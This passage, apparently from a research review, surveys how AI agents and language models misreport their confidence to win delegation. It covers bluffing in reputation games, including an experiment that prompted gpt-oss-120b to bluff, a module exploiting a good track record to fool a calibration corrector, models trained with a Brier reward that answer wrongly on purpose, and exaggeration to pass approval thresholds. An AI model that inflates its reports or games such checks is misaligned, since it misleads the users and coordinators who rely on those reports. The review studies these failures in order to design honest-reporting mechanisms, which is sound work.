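A more patient agent in the fragile region bluffs on some hard tasks. It can't stop bluffing entirely, because the user would then blame every failure on bad luck and bluffs would again go unpunished. In one kind of equilibrium, the agent bluffs just often enough that a failure leaves the user indifferent about trusting it again. With δ = 0.25, she then forgives 61% of failures, which makes a bluff worth as much to the agent as the truth. If the agent cares more about the future, she forgives more often, but the agent bluffs at the same rate.

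How often a patient strategic agent bluffs on hard tasks depends on the user's beliefs. If she thinks the agent is able with probability 0.7 and honest with probability 0.5, it bluffs on 47% of them. If she raises her probability that it is honest to 0.7, the rate rises to 93%, because she blames more of the failures on bad luck. At 0.9, the agent's reputation is robust and it bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the future. Reputation therefore deters bluffing least when the user is most willing to explain away a failure.

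The relation reverses when she doubts the agent's honesty. A "low" report lowers her estimate of the agent's ability but raises her estimate of its honesty, since strategic agents send it less often than honest ones. If she thinks the agent has a 0.3 probability of being honest, a "low" report keeps her trust only when bluffing is common enough to make the report strong evidence of honesty. In that case, the agent bluffs on 71% of hard tasks.

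### When an agent hides its strength

A strategic agent may also under-report, by reporting "low" on an easy task. This pays only if the user treats a "low" at least as favourably as a "high". Let σ_easy and σ_hard be the probabilities that a strategic agent reports "high" on easy and hard tasks. Counting honest agents too, easy tasks lead to a "high" with probability h + (1 − h)σ_easy, and hard ones with probability (1 − h)σ_hard. A "low" is at least as good a sign of an easy task as a "high" only if

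σ_hard − σ_easy ≥ h / (1 − h).

The left-hand side can't exceed 1, so h can be at most one half. Arghal and colleagues prove that when under-reporting affects payoffs in equilibrium, strategic agents report "low" on every easy task and "high" on some hard ones, and the user believes honest agents are a minority. Changing the fee or the reward does not change this limit on her beliefs.

### What the theorems assume

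Arghal and colleagues solve only a two-round game, in which the second round represents all later interactions and has a weight of 1 − δ. They also assume that past events matter only through the user's current beliefs, that able and less able strategic agents follow the same reporting rule, and that the user never delegates just to learn about the agent.

Arghal and colleagues also discard any equilibrium whose last-round play is strictly worse for both players than another equilibrium available at that point. Without this rule, the user could respond to a "high" report in the first round by refusing to delegate in the second, even though both would gain from delegation. That threat can make a strategic agent indifferent between lying and telling the truth, which makes truthful reporting possible in the first round.

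The coordinator that permanently dropped a module after one failure relied on a similar threat, since both sides would have gained from starting again. A human user might well relent, but a designer could write the exclusion into a coordinator's code. The impossibility of honest reporting is therefore more of a concern with human users than with software that follows a fixed rule.

### Putting a language model in the agent's place

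Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. In the prompt, they gave the model its true chance of success, the user's beliefs about its honesty and ability, and the weight δ. They also told it that it was able and strategic, that a strategic agent's signal need not be true, and that it should maximise its total payoff. The experiment therefore measures how a model bluffs when it has permission and a reason to, not how often it would bluff without such instructions.

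The researchers combined 25 pairs of beliefs with four values of δ to make 100 states. In each state, they asked for 20 first-round reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one, and 3,999 of the 4,000 responses were valid. The model's 56% rate of false high reports, mentioned earlier, is the average over these states. On easy tasks it reported high confidence 98% of the time. It bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 states. The average bluffing rates were:

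| Starting beliefs | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust, equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile, model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile, equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| User would not trust a "high" in the last round, model | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

The equilibrium makes no prediction for the last row, where the report cannot affect the agent's payoff. None of the 25 belief pairs falls in the exposed region, which is very small at these parameters.

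In the fragile region, the model bluffed more once δ passed the threshold of 0.46, as the theory predicts. But it also bluffed more above that threshold in the robust region, where it should always have bluffed. In the fragile region at low δ, the model's average bluffing rate was close to the equilibrium average of 57%, but the match did not hold across beliefs. The equilibrium rates range from 14% to 93% depending on the belief, while the model's rates stayed between 52% and 62%.

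The model also stated the payoff it expected from each report, which helps explain these differences. It mostly acted on these estimates, choosing the report they favoured 95% of the time. But the estimates were too pessimistic. It put the chance that the user would act on a "high" at 68% in cases where she was certain to do so. In the robust region, where the next fee was safe, it expected only 44% of that fee. Better strategic reasoning would therefore have made this model bluff more.

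The bluffing rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. The 56% figure comes from a prompt that asked the model to work out its payoffs before it reported. With four other prompts that also described each side's information, the average bluffing rates were between 62% and 86%. The 56% figure is therefore a result for one model under one prompt, and the lowest of the five.

### Real questions

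The researchers also gave the model real tasks, multiple-choice mathematics questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark. The model now had to estimate its own chance of being right and could report any confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers collected 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions, with one answer in each pair given in response to a plain request and the other given inside the game.

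| | Plain request | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but higher confidence accounts for only about a third of the increase. The rest came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. Better evidence of distorted reporting is that reported confidence differed less between right and wrong answers. In the game, 56% of reports were exactly 1, so the user could no longer use them to rank the tasks.

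### What can the user recover?

Even a user who knows the agent's reporting rule can't tell apart two tasks that get the same report. Suppose every agent is strategic, reports "high" on all easy tasks and 56% of hard ones, and has a known ability. Using the experiment's payoffs, delegating an easy task gains the user 0.25 compared with doing it herself, and delegating a hard one loses her 0.45. Her average gains in a single round are:

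| | Able agent | Less able agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Distorted reports, taken at face value | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Distorted reports, with the distortion known | 0.15 | 0 |

With the able agent, delegating after a "high" report is still worthwhile, so she loses 0.05 whether or not she knows about the distortion. With the less able agent, she does better to stop delegating, which recovers 0.15 of the 0.20 she would otherwise lose. She could recover the remaining 0.05 only if the reports separated easy tasks from hard ones.

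Arghal and colleagues' earlier figures come from applying the same split to the model's measured behaviour over both rounds. A user who takes the reports at face value suffers a 68% loss, and 71% of that loss is unrecoverable. She could avoid the rest of the loss only if she knew the reporting rule and held correct beliefs about the agents she faced. The unrecoverable share rises from 59% when she thinks an agent has a 10% chance of being honest to 95% when she thinks it has a 90% chance.

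These figures depend on behaviour that the experiment did not measure. About two thirds of the loss falls in the second round, where the researchers assumed that every strategic agent always bluffs. They also applied the able agent's reporting rule to less able agents. When they tested the model in the less able role on 20 states, using a different prompt, its rate of bluffing on hard tasks was 11 percentage points lower, so the true loss is probably somewhat smaller.

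The damage is smaller when more agents are able, but it does not disappear. If all agents are strategic and none is able, a user who accepts their reports loses 562% of the potential gains, leaving her much worse off than with no agent. If all of them are able, she loses 36%. She breaks even when 64% are able. Knowing the reporting rule can hurt her if she is wrong about the agents' ability. When more than 73% are able, knowing the rule makes her worse off on average across the range of beliefs in the experiment, because she turns away too many good agents.

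### Coordinators that learn to discount

Many coordinators pick the most confident component without tracking how reliable its reports have been. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) audited a discussion protocol of this kind in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*. In each round, every agent privately submits an answer and a confidence score, and the agent with the highest score writes the next public message. The main data come from groups of three copies of gpt-oss-120b working on 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The protocol did not reward agents for speaking, so the audit tests whether confidence is useful even without such a reward.

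Choosing the most confident agent's answer gave a right answer 49.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for choosing a valid answer at random. Even a perfect selector would have reached only 54.9%, because few rounds had both right and wrong answers. Average confidence was 79%, while accuracy was 52%. Confidence partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72.

Jiang and colleagues then fitted a correction on half of the problems and tested it on the other half. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.278 to 0.008, but left the AUROC at 0.72 because it never reversed the order of two scores. With Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, the AUROC was only 0.54 on one benchmark and 0.44 on another. Picking the most confident agent did 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points worse than picking at random, and correcting the scale of the scores would not make them a good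 way to choose.

The audit also found that the chosen agent's public answer differed from its private one 20.4% of the time in the main data. In those cases, a track record based on private answers would credit or blame the agent for an answer it never gave the group. Changing answers lowered overall accuracy by 1.7 percentage points in the main data, but raised it by 0.9 to 12.2 points in the other three combinations of model and benchmark.

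A coordinator can change the order of reports from different components if it corrects each one separately. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, describes a method that does this while the system is running. It divides confidence into three equal bands and keeps two running averages for each model in each band, one of its accuracy and one of its stated confidence. Each new outcome gets a weight of 4%, so results from more than a few dozen tasks ago have little influence. The correction factor is

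γ = average accuracy / average stated confidence.

If a model has averaged 90% confidence and 60% accuracy in the top band, its factor is 0.67, and its next report of 90% becomes 60%. The band's own factor gets a weight of n/(n + 100), where n is the number of observations in the band, so when there are few observations the method relies mainly on the model's record across all bands. The corrected scores then serve as weights in a vote over the answers.

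Armstrong tested the method with 18 models. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate. When one model was right and another wrong on the same task, the more confident one was right less than half the time. On two of three programming benchmarks, the corrections raised the accuracy of the selected answers by 4.3 and 14.0 percentage points over voting on uncorrected confidence.

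A designer might want to lower a model's rating quickly after a failure and raise it slowly after a success, as people often do with trust. Armstrong proves that this biases the rating even when the model's behaviour never changes. If a model succeeds 80% of the time and failures count twice as much as successes, the average rating settles at 67%.

In the main tests, the coordinator learned whether every model's answer was right, including answers it did not select. Armstrong limits the main conclusion to settings where feedback is available for the participating models. A user who delegates to a single agent gets much less feedback. Armstrong ran a diagnostic test in which only the model with the highest corrected confidence received an update. Under that rule, a model with a few unlucky results may stop being chosen, so that its low rating never changes. Random audits of the other models'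 answers would supply some of the missing outcomes.

The tests also held the models' behaviour fixed. A module that reports 0.9 on every task and succeeds on 60% of them ends up with a corrected score of 0.6 every time. That score is calibrated but the same for every task, so with an approval threshold of 0.7 the coordinator never uses the module, even on its strong tasks.

A module that knew the method could also build up a good record and then exploit it. Suppose it has always reported 0.8 in the top band, has succeeded 80% of the time, and has never used the other bands. Its correction factor is 1, so if it now reports complete confidence in a task it expects to fail, the coordinator leaves the report unchanged. After the failure, its average accuracy falls to 0.768 and its average confidence rises to 0.808, which lowers the factor to 0.95. Its next report of 0.8 still counts as 0.76.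 Giving each outcome more weight would increase the penalty for lying, but it would also increase the penalty an honest module receives for each unlucky failure.

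## Why does scoring accuracy fail once the report decides who acts?

Armstrong's corrections penalise a false report only by discounting later ones, so a module with a good record can exploit them. A scoring rule instead rewards or penalises the report itself, by an amount that depends on what the component reported and whether the coordinator later learns that the task succeeded or failed. Under a proper scoring rule, the honest report has the best expected result.

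### The Brier score

The oldest such rule comes from Brier's 1950 work on weather forecasts, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). A component that reports r loses (1 − r)² if it succeeds and r² if it fails. If it believes that its chance of success is p, its expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected loss is lowest when r = p and higher for every other report, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. A weak module with a 0.3 chance of success has an expected loss of 0.21 if it reports 0.3 and 0.57 if it reports 0.9.

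The logarithmic score is ln r after a success and ln(1 − r) after a failure. It is also strictly proper, because its expected value, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), peaks at r = p. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, with a penalty of 4.6 rather than 0.98 for a failure after a report of 0.99.

### Training language models on a score

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model answered trivia questions and then stated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers held the answers fixed and rewarded only the confidence, so the model could not raise its score by changing its answers.

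They measured the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. All the models in this table trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Model | Test questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
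| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | MedQA (medicine) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The rise in AUROC shows that the models became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, rather than just lowering every confidence score by the same amount. Llama-3-8B improved in this way while its accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%. Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that the models already held information about their own accuracy and learned to express it. A score can therefore repair at least part of a readout failure. The repair did not fully transfer to other questions, because the calibration error on CommonsenseQA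 did not fall. The largest model had nine billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

Training becomes harder when the model learns its answers and its confidence together. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence has a Brier loss of zero, while an honest attempt with chance p loses p(1 − p) on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models learn this trick. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B on several question sets, including one in which they had removed some of the source texts that the model needed. Its accuracy on that set was:

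| Reward | Expected reward for an honest report | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Minus the Brier loss | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier loss | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 for a right answer, minus twice the Brier loss | 2p² − p | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

When trained with the Brier loss alone, the model stopped giving right answers. Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer fixes this, because the expected reward becomes p², where p is the chance that the answer is right, so the model always does better by trying. If the Brier loss counts double, the expected reward is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions, and it sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The same reward drove accuracy to almost zero on one set of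 mathematics problems but barely changed it on another, so a bad incentive does not always produce the bad behaviour.

Damani and colleagues had proposed the combination that worked, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes as reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Tan and colleagues found that it produced well-calibrated confidence on one of the mathematics sets, while rewarding only right answers left the model overconfident. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method to the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *SanSi* (2026) trains a decision model with a reward that amounts to a Brier score. In all three runs, its calibration error was lower than with ordinary supervised training, at 0.064 to 0.093 compared with 0.079 to 0.100.

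### Adding a benefit from approval

In all of this training, the reward depended only on the answer, the confidence and the truth. A deployed component may also gain when its report persuades the coordinator to let it act. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study what happens when the two rewards are combined. Let w_C be the weight on the score, w_A the weight on the benefit, and q(r) the probability that the coordinator approves a component that reports r. If the task reward is 1, the component's expected payoff, leaving out the constant, is

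−w_C(r − p)² + w_A q(r).

Suppose first that the probability of approval equals the report, so q(r) = r. Setting the slope of the payoff to zero gives

r = p + w_A/(2w_C).

With weights of 1 on the score and 0.2 on the benefit, the component adds 0.1 to its true chance. This exaggeration lowers its accuracy score by 0.01 and raises its benefit from approval by 0.02. A heavier weight on the score shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it, because exaggerating by δ loses w_C δ² in accuracy and gains w_A δ in approval, and the loss is smaller than the gain when δ is small enough. Lovén and colleagues prove the same for any smooth, strictly proper score. Such a score is flat near the truth, so any smooth benefit that varies with the report makes some component misreport.

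How much a component exaggerates depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, it exaggerates by roughly w_A p(1 − p)/w_C. With the same weights, that is about 0.05 when the chance p is 0.5 and less than 0.02 when p is 0.9.

The expected Brier loss has the same form as Kartik's lying cost, k(m − ω)², and a similar effect. A coordinator that knows the weights can recover a component's true chance of success from any report below 1 by subtracting 0.1. It cannot recover chances above 0.9, because every component with such a chance reports 1. The linear rule is also a poor way to decide who acts, because it approves a component with a 0.3 chance of success 40% of the time.

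A coordinator is more likely to use an approval threshold t. A component with a chance below t can either report honestly and get no benefit, or report exactly t and get w_A. It inflates its report when

w_A > w_C(t − p)².

If p is 0.7 and t is 0.8, the accuracy penalty for the lie is only 0.01 times w_C. With w_C at 1 and the other weight at 0.2, every component with a chance between 0.353 and 0.8 reports 0.8, and the coordinator cannot tell them apart. To limit the lying to components within 0.05 of the threshold, the designer would have to raise w_C from 1 to 80.

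As with fees in cheap talk, honesty is easier when the types are far apart. The weak module from the two-type game has a chance of 0.3 and earns a fee of 1 per use. If the threshold is 0.7, a score weight of 6.25 is enough to deter it.

### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

Lovén and colleagues prove a trilemma in which no component can be fully helpful, calibrated and autonomous if, on some tasks, the best action's chance of success is below the approval threshold. A component is helpful if it always chooses the action with the highest task reward, calibrated if its report equals its true chance of success on every single task, and autonomous if the coordinator approves everything it proposes.

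Suppose a coding agent can rewrite a whole program, with a 0.7 chance of success and a task reward of 1, or patch one function, with a 0.9 chance and a task reward of 0.4. The threshold is 0.8. The agent can achieve any two of the goals:

| Goals achieved | Action | Report | Coordinator's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and calibration | Rewrite | 0.7 | Refuses |
| Helpfulness and autonomy | Rewrite | 0.8 | Approves |
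| Calibration and autonomy | Patch | 0.9 | Approves |

A helpful agent proposes the rewrite, and if it is also calibrated, it reports 0.7, so the coordinator refuses. This proof doesn't involve incentives, and its conclusion nearly restates the purpose of a threshold, since a coordinator that approved every honest proposal would not be screening anything. The formulas for inflation are more informative because they predict which goal a component will sacrifice and by how much. The definition of helpfulness is generous because it counts the action the agent selects, so the refused rewrite scores as fully helpful even if nobody carries it out.

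The result depends on the strict definition of calibration, which for a component that knows its own chances of success means reporting them honestly. Suppose an agent's best action has a 0.95 chance of success on half its tasks and 0.75 on the rest. If it reports 0.85 every time, its reports match its overall success rate, the coordinator always approves, and the agent never has to take a worse action. It achieves all three goals under the weaker definition, but only by hiding which tasks are risky.

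### Why the coordinator still wants a threshold

Since the threshold tempts components to lie, a coordinator might try a gentler rule. Lovén and colleagues show that it would usually do worse. Suppose the coordinator benefits from approving components with a chance of at least 0.7 and loses by approving the others. It knows the two weights and can commit to a rule in advance. Its best rule is to approve reports of at least

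t = 0.7 + √(w_A/w_C).

If w_A is 0.04 and w_C is 1, the threshold is 0.9. A component with a 0.7 chance of success is then just willing to report 0.9, since the lie lowers its expected score by 0.2² = 0.04, which equals w_A. Components with chances between 0.7 and 0.9 report 0.9, and those below 0.7 report honestly and are not approved. The coordinator approves exactly the components it should, even though many of them misreport. Under a linear rule, the probability of approval would rise gradually with the chance of success, so the coordinator would approve some bad components and refuse some good ones.

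Good decisions therefore do not require honest reports, but the reports are useless for anything else. A second user who needs a chance of at least 0.85 cannot tell which components reporting 0.9 are suitable. The rule also fails if the designer misjudges the stakes. If w_A is really 0.09, components with chances as low as 0.6 pass the threshold of 0.9.

When the benefit is too large, no threshold is high enough. With w_A at 0.2, the formula gives a threshold of 1.15, but reports cannot exceed 1. Even if the coordinator approves only reports of 1, every component with a chance above 0.553 will report 1. In this example, the threshold works perfectly only if w_A is at most 0.09 times w_C. Above that limit, Lovén and colleagues do not know the best rule, but they show that approving some reports only part of the time can beat a threshold. Their proof also requires the Brier score, the same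 task reward for every component, and components that cannot switch to a safer action.

### How many tasks reveal an inflated report?

A coordinator can look for inflation by comparing reports with success rates. Lovén and colleagues prove that detecting a gap of Δ between the two takes a number of observations proportional to 1/Δ², as long as the reports are not close to 0 or 1. Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the number of observations needed. If a component reports 0.8 but succeeds 70% of the time, their formula guarantees error rates of at most 5% after about 600 tasks. The formula is conservative, and a standard approximation gives a number closer to 200.

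False claims of certainty are easier to detect because a single failure disproves them. If a component always reports a success probability of 1 but succeeds only 90% of the time, 29 tasks give a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

These figures assume the gap is the same on every task. They are too low if honest reports of 0.8 are mixed with inflated ones, because the average gap is then smaller.

### The 540-configuration experiment

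Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on 100 tasks (40 arithmetic, 30 factual and 30 programming). For each task and each of five random seeds, Qwen-2.5-7B generated 32 answers. A selection program then picked the answer with the highest payoff from the first N. The payoff was the Brier score plus a benefit if the confidence reached the threshold. Six values of N, six ratios of w_A to w_C, three thresholds and five seeds make 540 configurations.

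In this experiment, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens, or word fragments, of its answer. They didn't use the confidence the model stated because it was almost useless. In an earlier version, 93% of the selected answers were given with complete certainty.

When approval brought no benefit, choosing the best of 32 answers cut the average Brier loss from 0.55 to 0.27. The loss rose to 0.39 when approval brought a benefit weighted four times as heavily as the score. On tasks where the model's success rate was below the threshold of 0.7, the share of selected answers with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 rose from 19% to 66%. The exaggeration grew with the benefit and levelled off once the benefit and the score had equal weight.

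The researchers repeated the experiment with two other models, and all five predictions passed their statistical tests each time. In the table below, Cohen's d measures a difference in units of standard deviation, while z and t are test statistics that also grow with the amount of data.

| Prediction | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Yi-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benefit from approval raises the Brier loss | d = 1.10 | d = 0.76 | d = 1.06 |
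| Exaggeration grows with the benefit | z = 3.76 | z = 2.76 | z = 2.71 |
| Confidence gathers just above the threshold | z = 30.2 | z = 26.4 | z = 14.9 |
| Exaggeration is greater on tasks below the threshold | d = 5.35 | d = 6.37 | d = 3.84 |
| Without the benefit, selection lowers the Brier loss | t = −13.1 | t = −10.9 | t = −21.0 |

The largest effects are the least informative. Lovén and colleagues warn that the d of 5.35 is too high because it treats every answer as separate instead of averaging by task. It also has little to do with approval. When they picked answers at random, d was 6.47 because the model was already overconfident on hard tasks. The other effects disappeared under random selection, so they do come from the payoff.

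Even so, the experiment gives little evidence on whether models learn to exaggerate. The model was never given the threshold and received no training. The selection program had the right answers and applied the payoff formula directly, so it was bound to favour confidence above the threshold whenever any of the 32 answers had it. The clustering of confidence just above thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 also depended on the selection method. It disappeared when the researchers used a program that preferred higher confidence among the answers above the threshold. They describe the experiment as a test of the mechanism and leave open whether training by gradient descent has the same effect.

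### Experts whose forecasts drive decisions

A scoring rule that normally encourages honest forecasts can fail when those forecasts determine a decision, even if the forecaster does not care which decision the coordinator makes. Suppose an expert forecasts the chances of success of two tools, and the coordinator uses the one with the higher forecast. As *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains, the coordinator then observes the outcome of only that tool, so an ordinary proper score no longer guarantees honesty.

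Suppose tool A has a 0.6 chance of success and tool B has a 0.1 chance. If the expert reports honestly, the coordinator chooses A and the expert's expected Brier loss is 0.24. If the expert reports 0 for A and 0.1 for B, the coordinator chooses B and the expected loss falls to 0.09. The expert steers the coordinator to the worse tool because that tool's failure is easier to predict, much as Tan and colleagues' model gave wrong answers on purpose.

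Othman and Sandholm gave the first formal treatment of this problem in 2010. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reports their result that no symmetric scoring rule gives the right incentives when the coordinator always takes the option with the best forecast. The Brier score is symmetric in that a forecast of 0.9 followed by success scores the same as a forecast of 0.1 followed by failure.

An asymmetric reward can correct the choice in this example. If the expert earns 1 for a success, minus the Brier loss, an honest expert expects to earn 0.36 when the coordinator chooses A and 0.01 when it chooses B. The expert now wants the coordinator to choose A and reports 0.6 for it. But any forecast below 0.6 for B earns the same reward, so the expert has no incentive to make that forecast honest. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) proved a general result of this kind. As Lovén and colleagues summarise it,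 a score can elicit only the expected value of the recommended action when reports drive the decision.

Other work changes the decision rule or adds forecasters. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) uses decision rules that give every option some chance of being chosen, which restores the incentive to report honestly. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the coordinator must then sometimes take an option it expects to be worse. *Joint Scoring Rules* keeps the decision rule deterministic and instead makes two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total score.

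Unlike these experts, Lovén and colleagues' component gains from approval itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) is closer to their setting because its experts also have a personal interest in the decision, which its payments are designed to offset. The trilemma also assumes that the coordinator scores every report, including those it rejects, so the expert's problem of unobserved outcomes does not arise.

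### When does the result apply?

Scoring every report is realistic in training, where the designer can run all the tasks and check the answers. In use, a coordinator that refuses a task usually never learns whether the component would have succeeded. If it scores only approved tasks, a component that inflates its report to the threshold t risks the full Brier loss, including the p(1 − p) that even an honest report incurs. With weights of 1 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, and a threshold of 0.8, components then inflate only if their chance of success is above 0.733, compared with 0.353 when the coordinator scores everything. But reports below the threshold are not scored, so the component has no reason to make them accurate. And if the weight on approval is only 0.1, a component with a 0.85 chance of success does better by reporting less than 0.8 to avoid being scored.

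The model also covers only a single report. A component that expects more tasks has a stronger reason not to lie, because lying could damage its reputation, but Arghal and colleagues' game shows that reputation alone often fails to prevent lying.

The impossibility applies only to exact maxima, and coming close may be good enough. If the best action falls below the threshold on 5% of tasks, a helpful and honest component still gets approval on the other 95%. Whether it stays honest on the remaining 5% depends on the weights. Under a threshold, the largest exaggeration is √(w_A/w_C), so it falls slowly as the score's weight, w_C, increases. Limiting it to 0.05 requires weighting the score 400 times as heavily as the benefit, w_A.

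Training may not find the exaggerated report even when exaggeration would be rewarded more than honesty. If a model has a chance of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.8, moving its report from 0.70 to 0.72 only lowers its score, so a training process that tries small changes could stay at the honest report. Lovén and colleagues prove that training pushes the average report upwards if reports vary randomly around that average, for instance with a normal distribution. But their proof allows reports below 0 or above 1, which real confidence reports cannot be. They also give a counterexample in which reports stay between 0 and 1, the chance is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.7. There, training pushes the reports down unless w_A is more than about 7.6 times w_C.

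Finally, the component must gain from being approved for tasks that the coordinator would rather refuse it. A model trained to complete tasks has this incentive if refused tasks earn it nothing. The module that shared the coordinator's payoff in the two-type game does not, because when it is weak, the fallback gives it a higher payoff. With a proper score added to that payoff, it would have no incentive to lie.

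A designer can also have a separate critic with no stake in approval report the component's chance of success. Lovén and colleagues show that a critic rewarded only for accuracy reports honestly, as long as it knows that chance as well as the component does. Small errors in the critic's estimates affect decisions more than they affect its score. If chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the estimates have a typical error of 0.05, the critic's average Brier loss rises by only 0.0025, but the coordinator wrongly approves about 2% of all tasks.

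## Which payments and audits restore truthful reports?

A separate critic doesn't help if only the component has information about its own chance of success. The designer then has to address the component's incentive to get approved, most directly by taking back what it gains from approval.

### Cancelling the benefit of approval

Under Craig Boutilier's compensation rule, from *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, the decision maker pays the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the resulting decision. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.8, approval was worth 0.2 to a component, and every component with a chance of success between 0.353 and 0.8 reported 0.8. If the coordinator deducts 0.2 from the score of each component it approves, only the Brier score remains, and every component does best to report honestly. Boutilier proves that every payment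 rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

The coordinator can announce the score and promise to deduct the benefit of whatever decision it makes, so the component doesn't need to know the threshold.

A component that is free to stay silent may need an extra payment. Suppose a module earns 1 per use and the coordinator pays a positive version of the Brier score, 1 minus the squared error. An honest module with a chance p has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p), which can be as low as 0.75. If it expects the coordinator to use it anyway, it can earn 1 by saying nothing. A flat payment of 0.25 for reporting removes the incentive to stay silent without changing what the module reports. The payment is unnecessary if the designer can require a report.

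The deduction must closely match the benefit of approval. If the coordinator deducts only 0.15 when approval is worth 0.2, the remaining benefit of 0.05 leads components with chances between 0.576 and 0.8 to report 0.8. Cancelling three quarters of the benefit only halves the range of components that lie. To limit exaggeration to 0.05, the designer would have to estimate the benefit to within about 1%. If the coordinator deducted too much, say 0.25, every component above the threshold would report just below it, and the coordinator would approve none of them. Boutilier shows that a score that penalises errors more heavily near the threshold reduces the problem, since lies change decisions only there.

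The rule also assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision. In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks for a weather forecast before deciding where to hold a ceremony, and will learn whether it rained whichever place is chosen. A coordinator that refuses a task rarely learns how it would have turned out.

### Choosing at random

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) solves the problem of missing outcomes by giving every option some chance of selection. The decision maker then divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it.

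This removes the incentive to lie for the expert who reported 0 for tool A, which had a 0.6 chance of success, to steer the coordinator towards tool B, which had a 0.1 chance. Suppose the coordinator uses the tool with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other tool 10% of the time. Dividing the loss on the tool used by the probability of using it cancels out that probability in the expected loss. The expert's expected loss is therefore the sum of its expected Brier losses on both tools, whichever one the coordinator favours. That sum is 0.33 for honest forecasts and 0.69 if the expert reports 0 for A.

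This requires the coordinator to use the worse tool sometimes, which lowers its success rate from 0.6 to 0.55. If it used the worse tool only 1% of the time, its success rate would be 0.595, but each score for that tool would be multiplied by 100. Chen and colleagues prove that when several experts revise a shared forecast, strict incentives for honesty require every option to have a positive probability of being chosen. The same requirement holds for a single expert, with only negligible exceptions.

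Later work relaxes this requirement when there are several forecasters. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), the forecasters report simultaneously, and each one's uncertainty about the other reports replaces the random choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that forecasters who compete for a fixed total score will report honestly on a group of options even if the coordinator randomises only over that group.

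Reweighting the score does little to deter lying if the component values being selected for its own sake. Chen and colleagues assume experts who do not care which option the decision maker takes. Reweighting makes the expected score independent of the decision, but the fee still depends on it. The weak module has a 0.3 chance of success, earns a fee of 1 per use and faces a threshold of 0.7. If the coordinator uses modules whose reports reach the threshold 99% of the time and all others 1% of the time, lying still raises the module's expected fee by 0.98. The score weight needed to deter the lie falls only from 6.25 to 6.125. The gain disappears only if the coordinator uses both groups equally often, which means ignoring the reports.

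### The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism

A coordinator may face both problems at once, with components that want selection and outcomes that it rarely sees. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, address both with the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM). Each component submits an answer and a probability r that the answer is right, and the coordinator gives its limited slots to the components with the highest reports. It then pays each component

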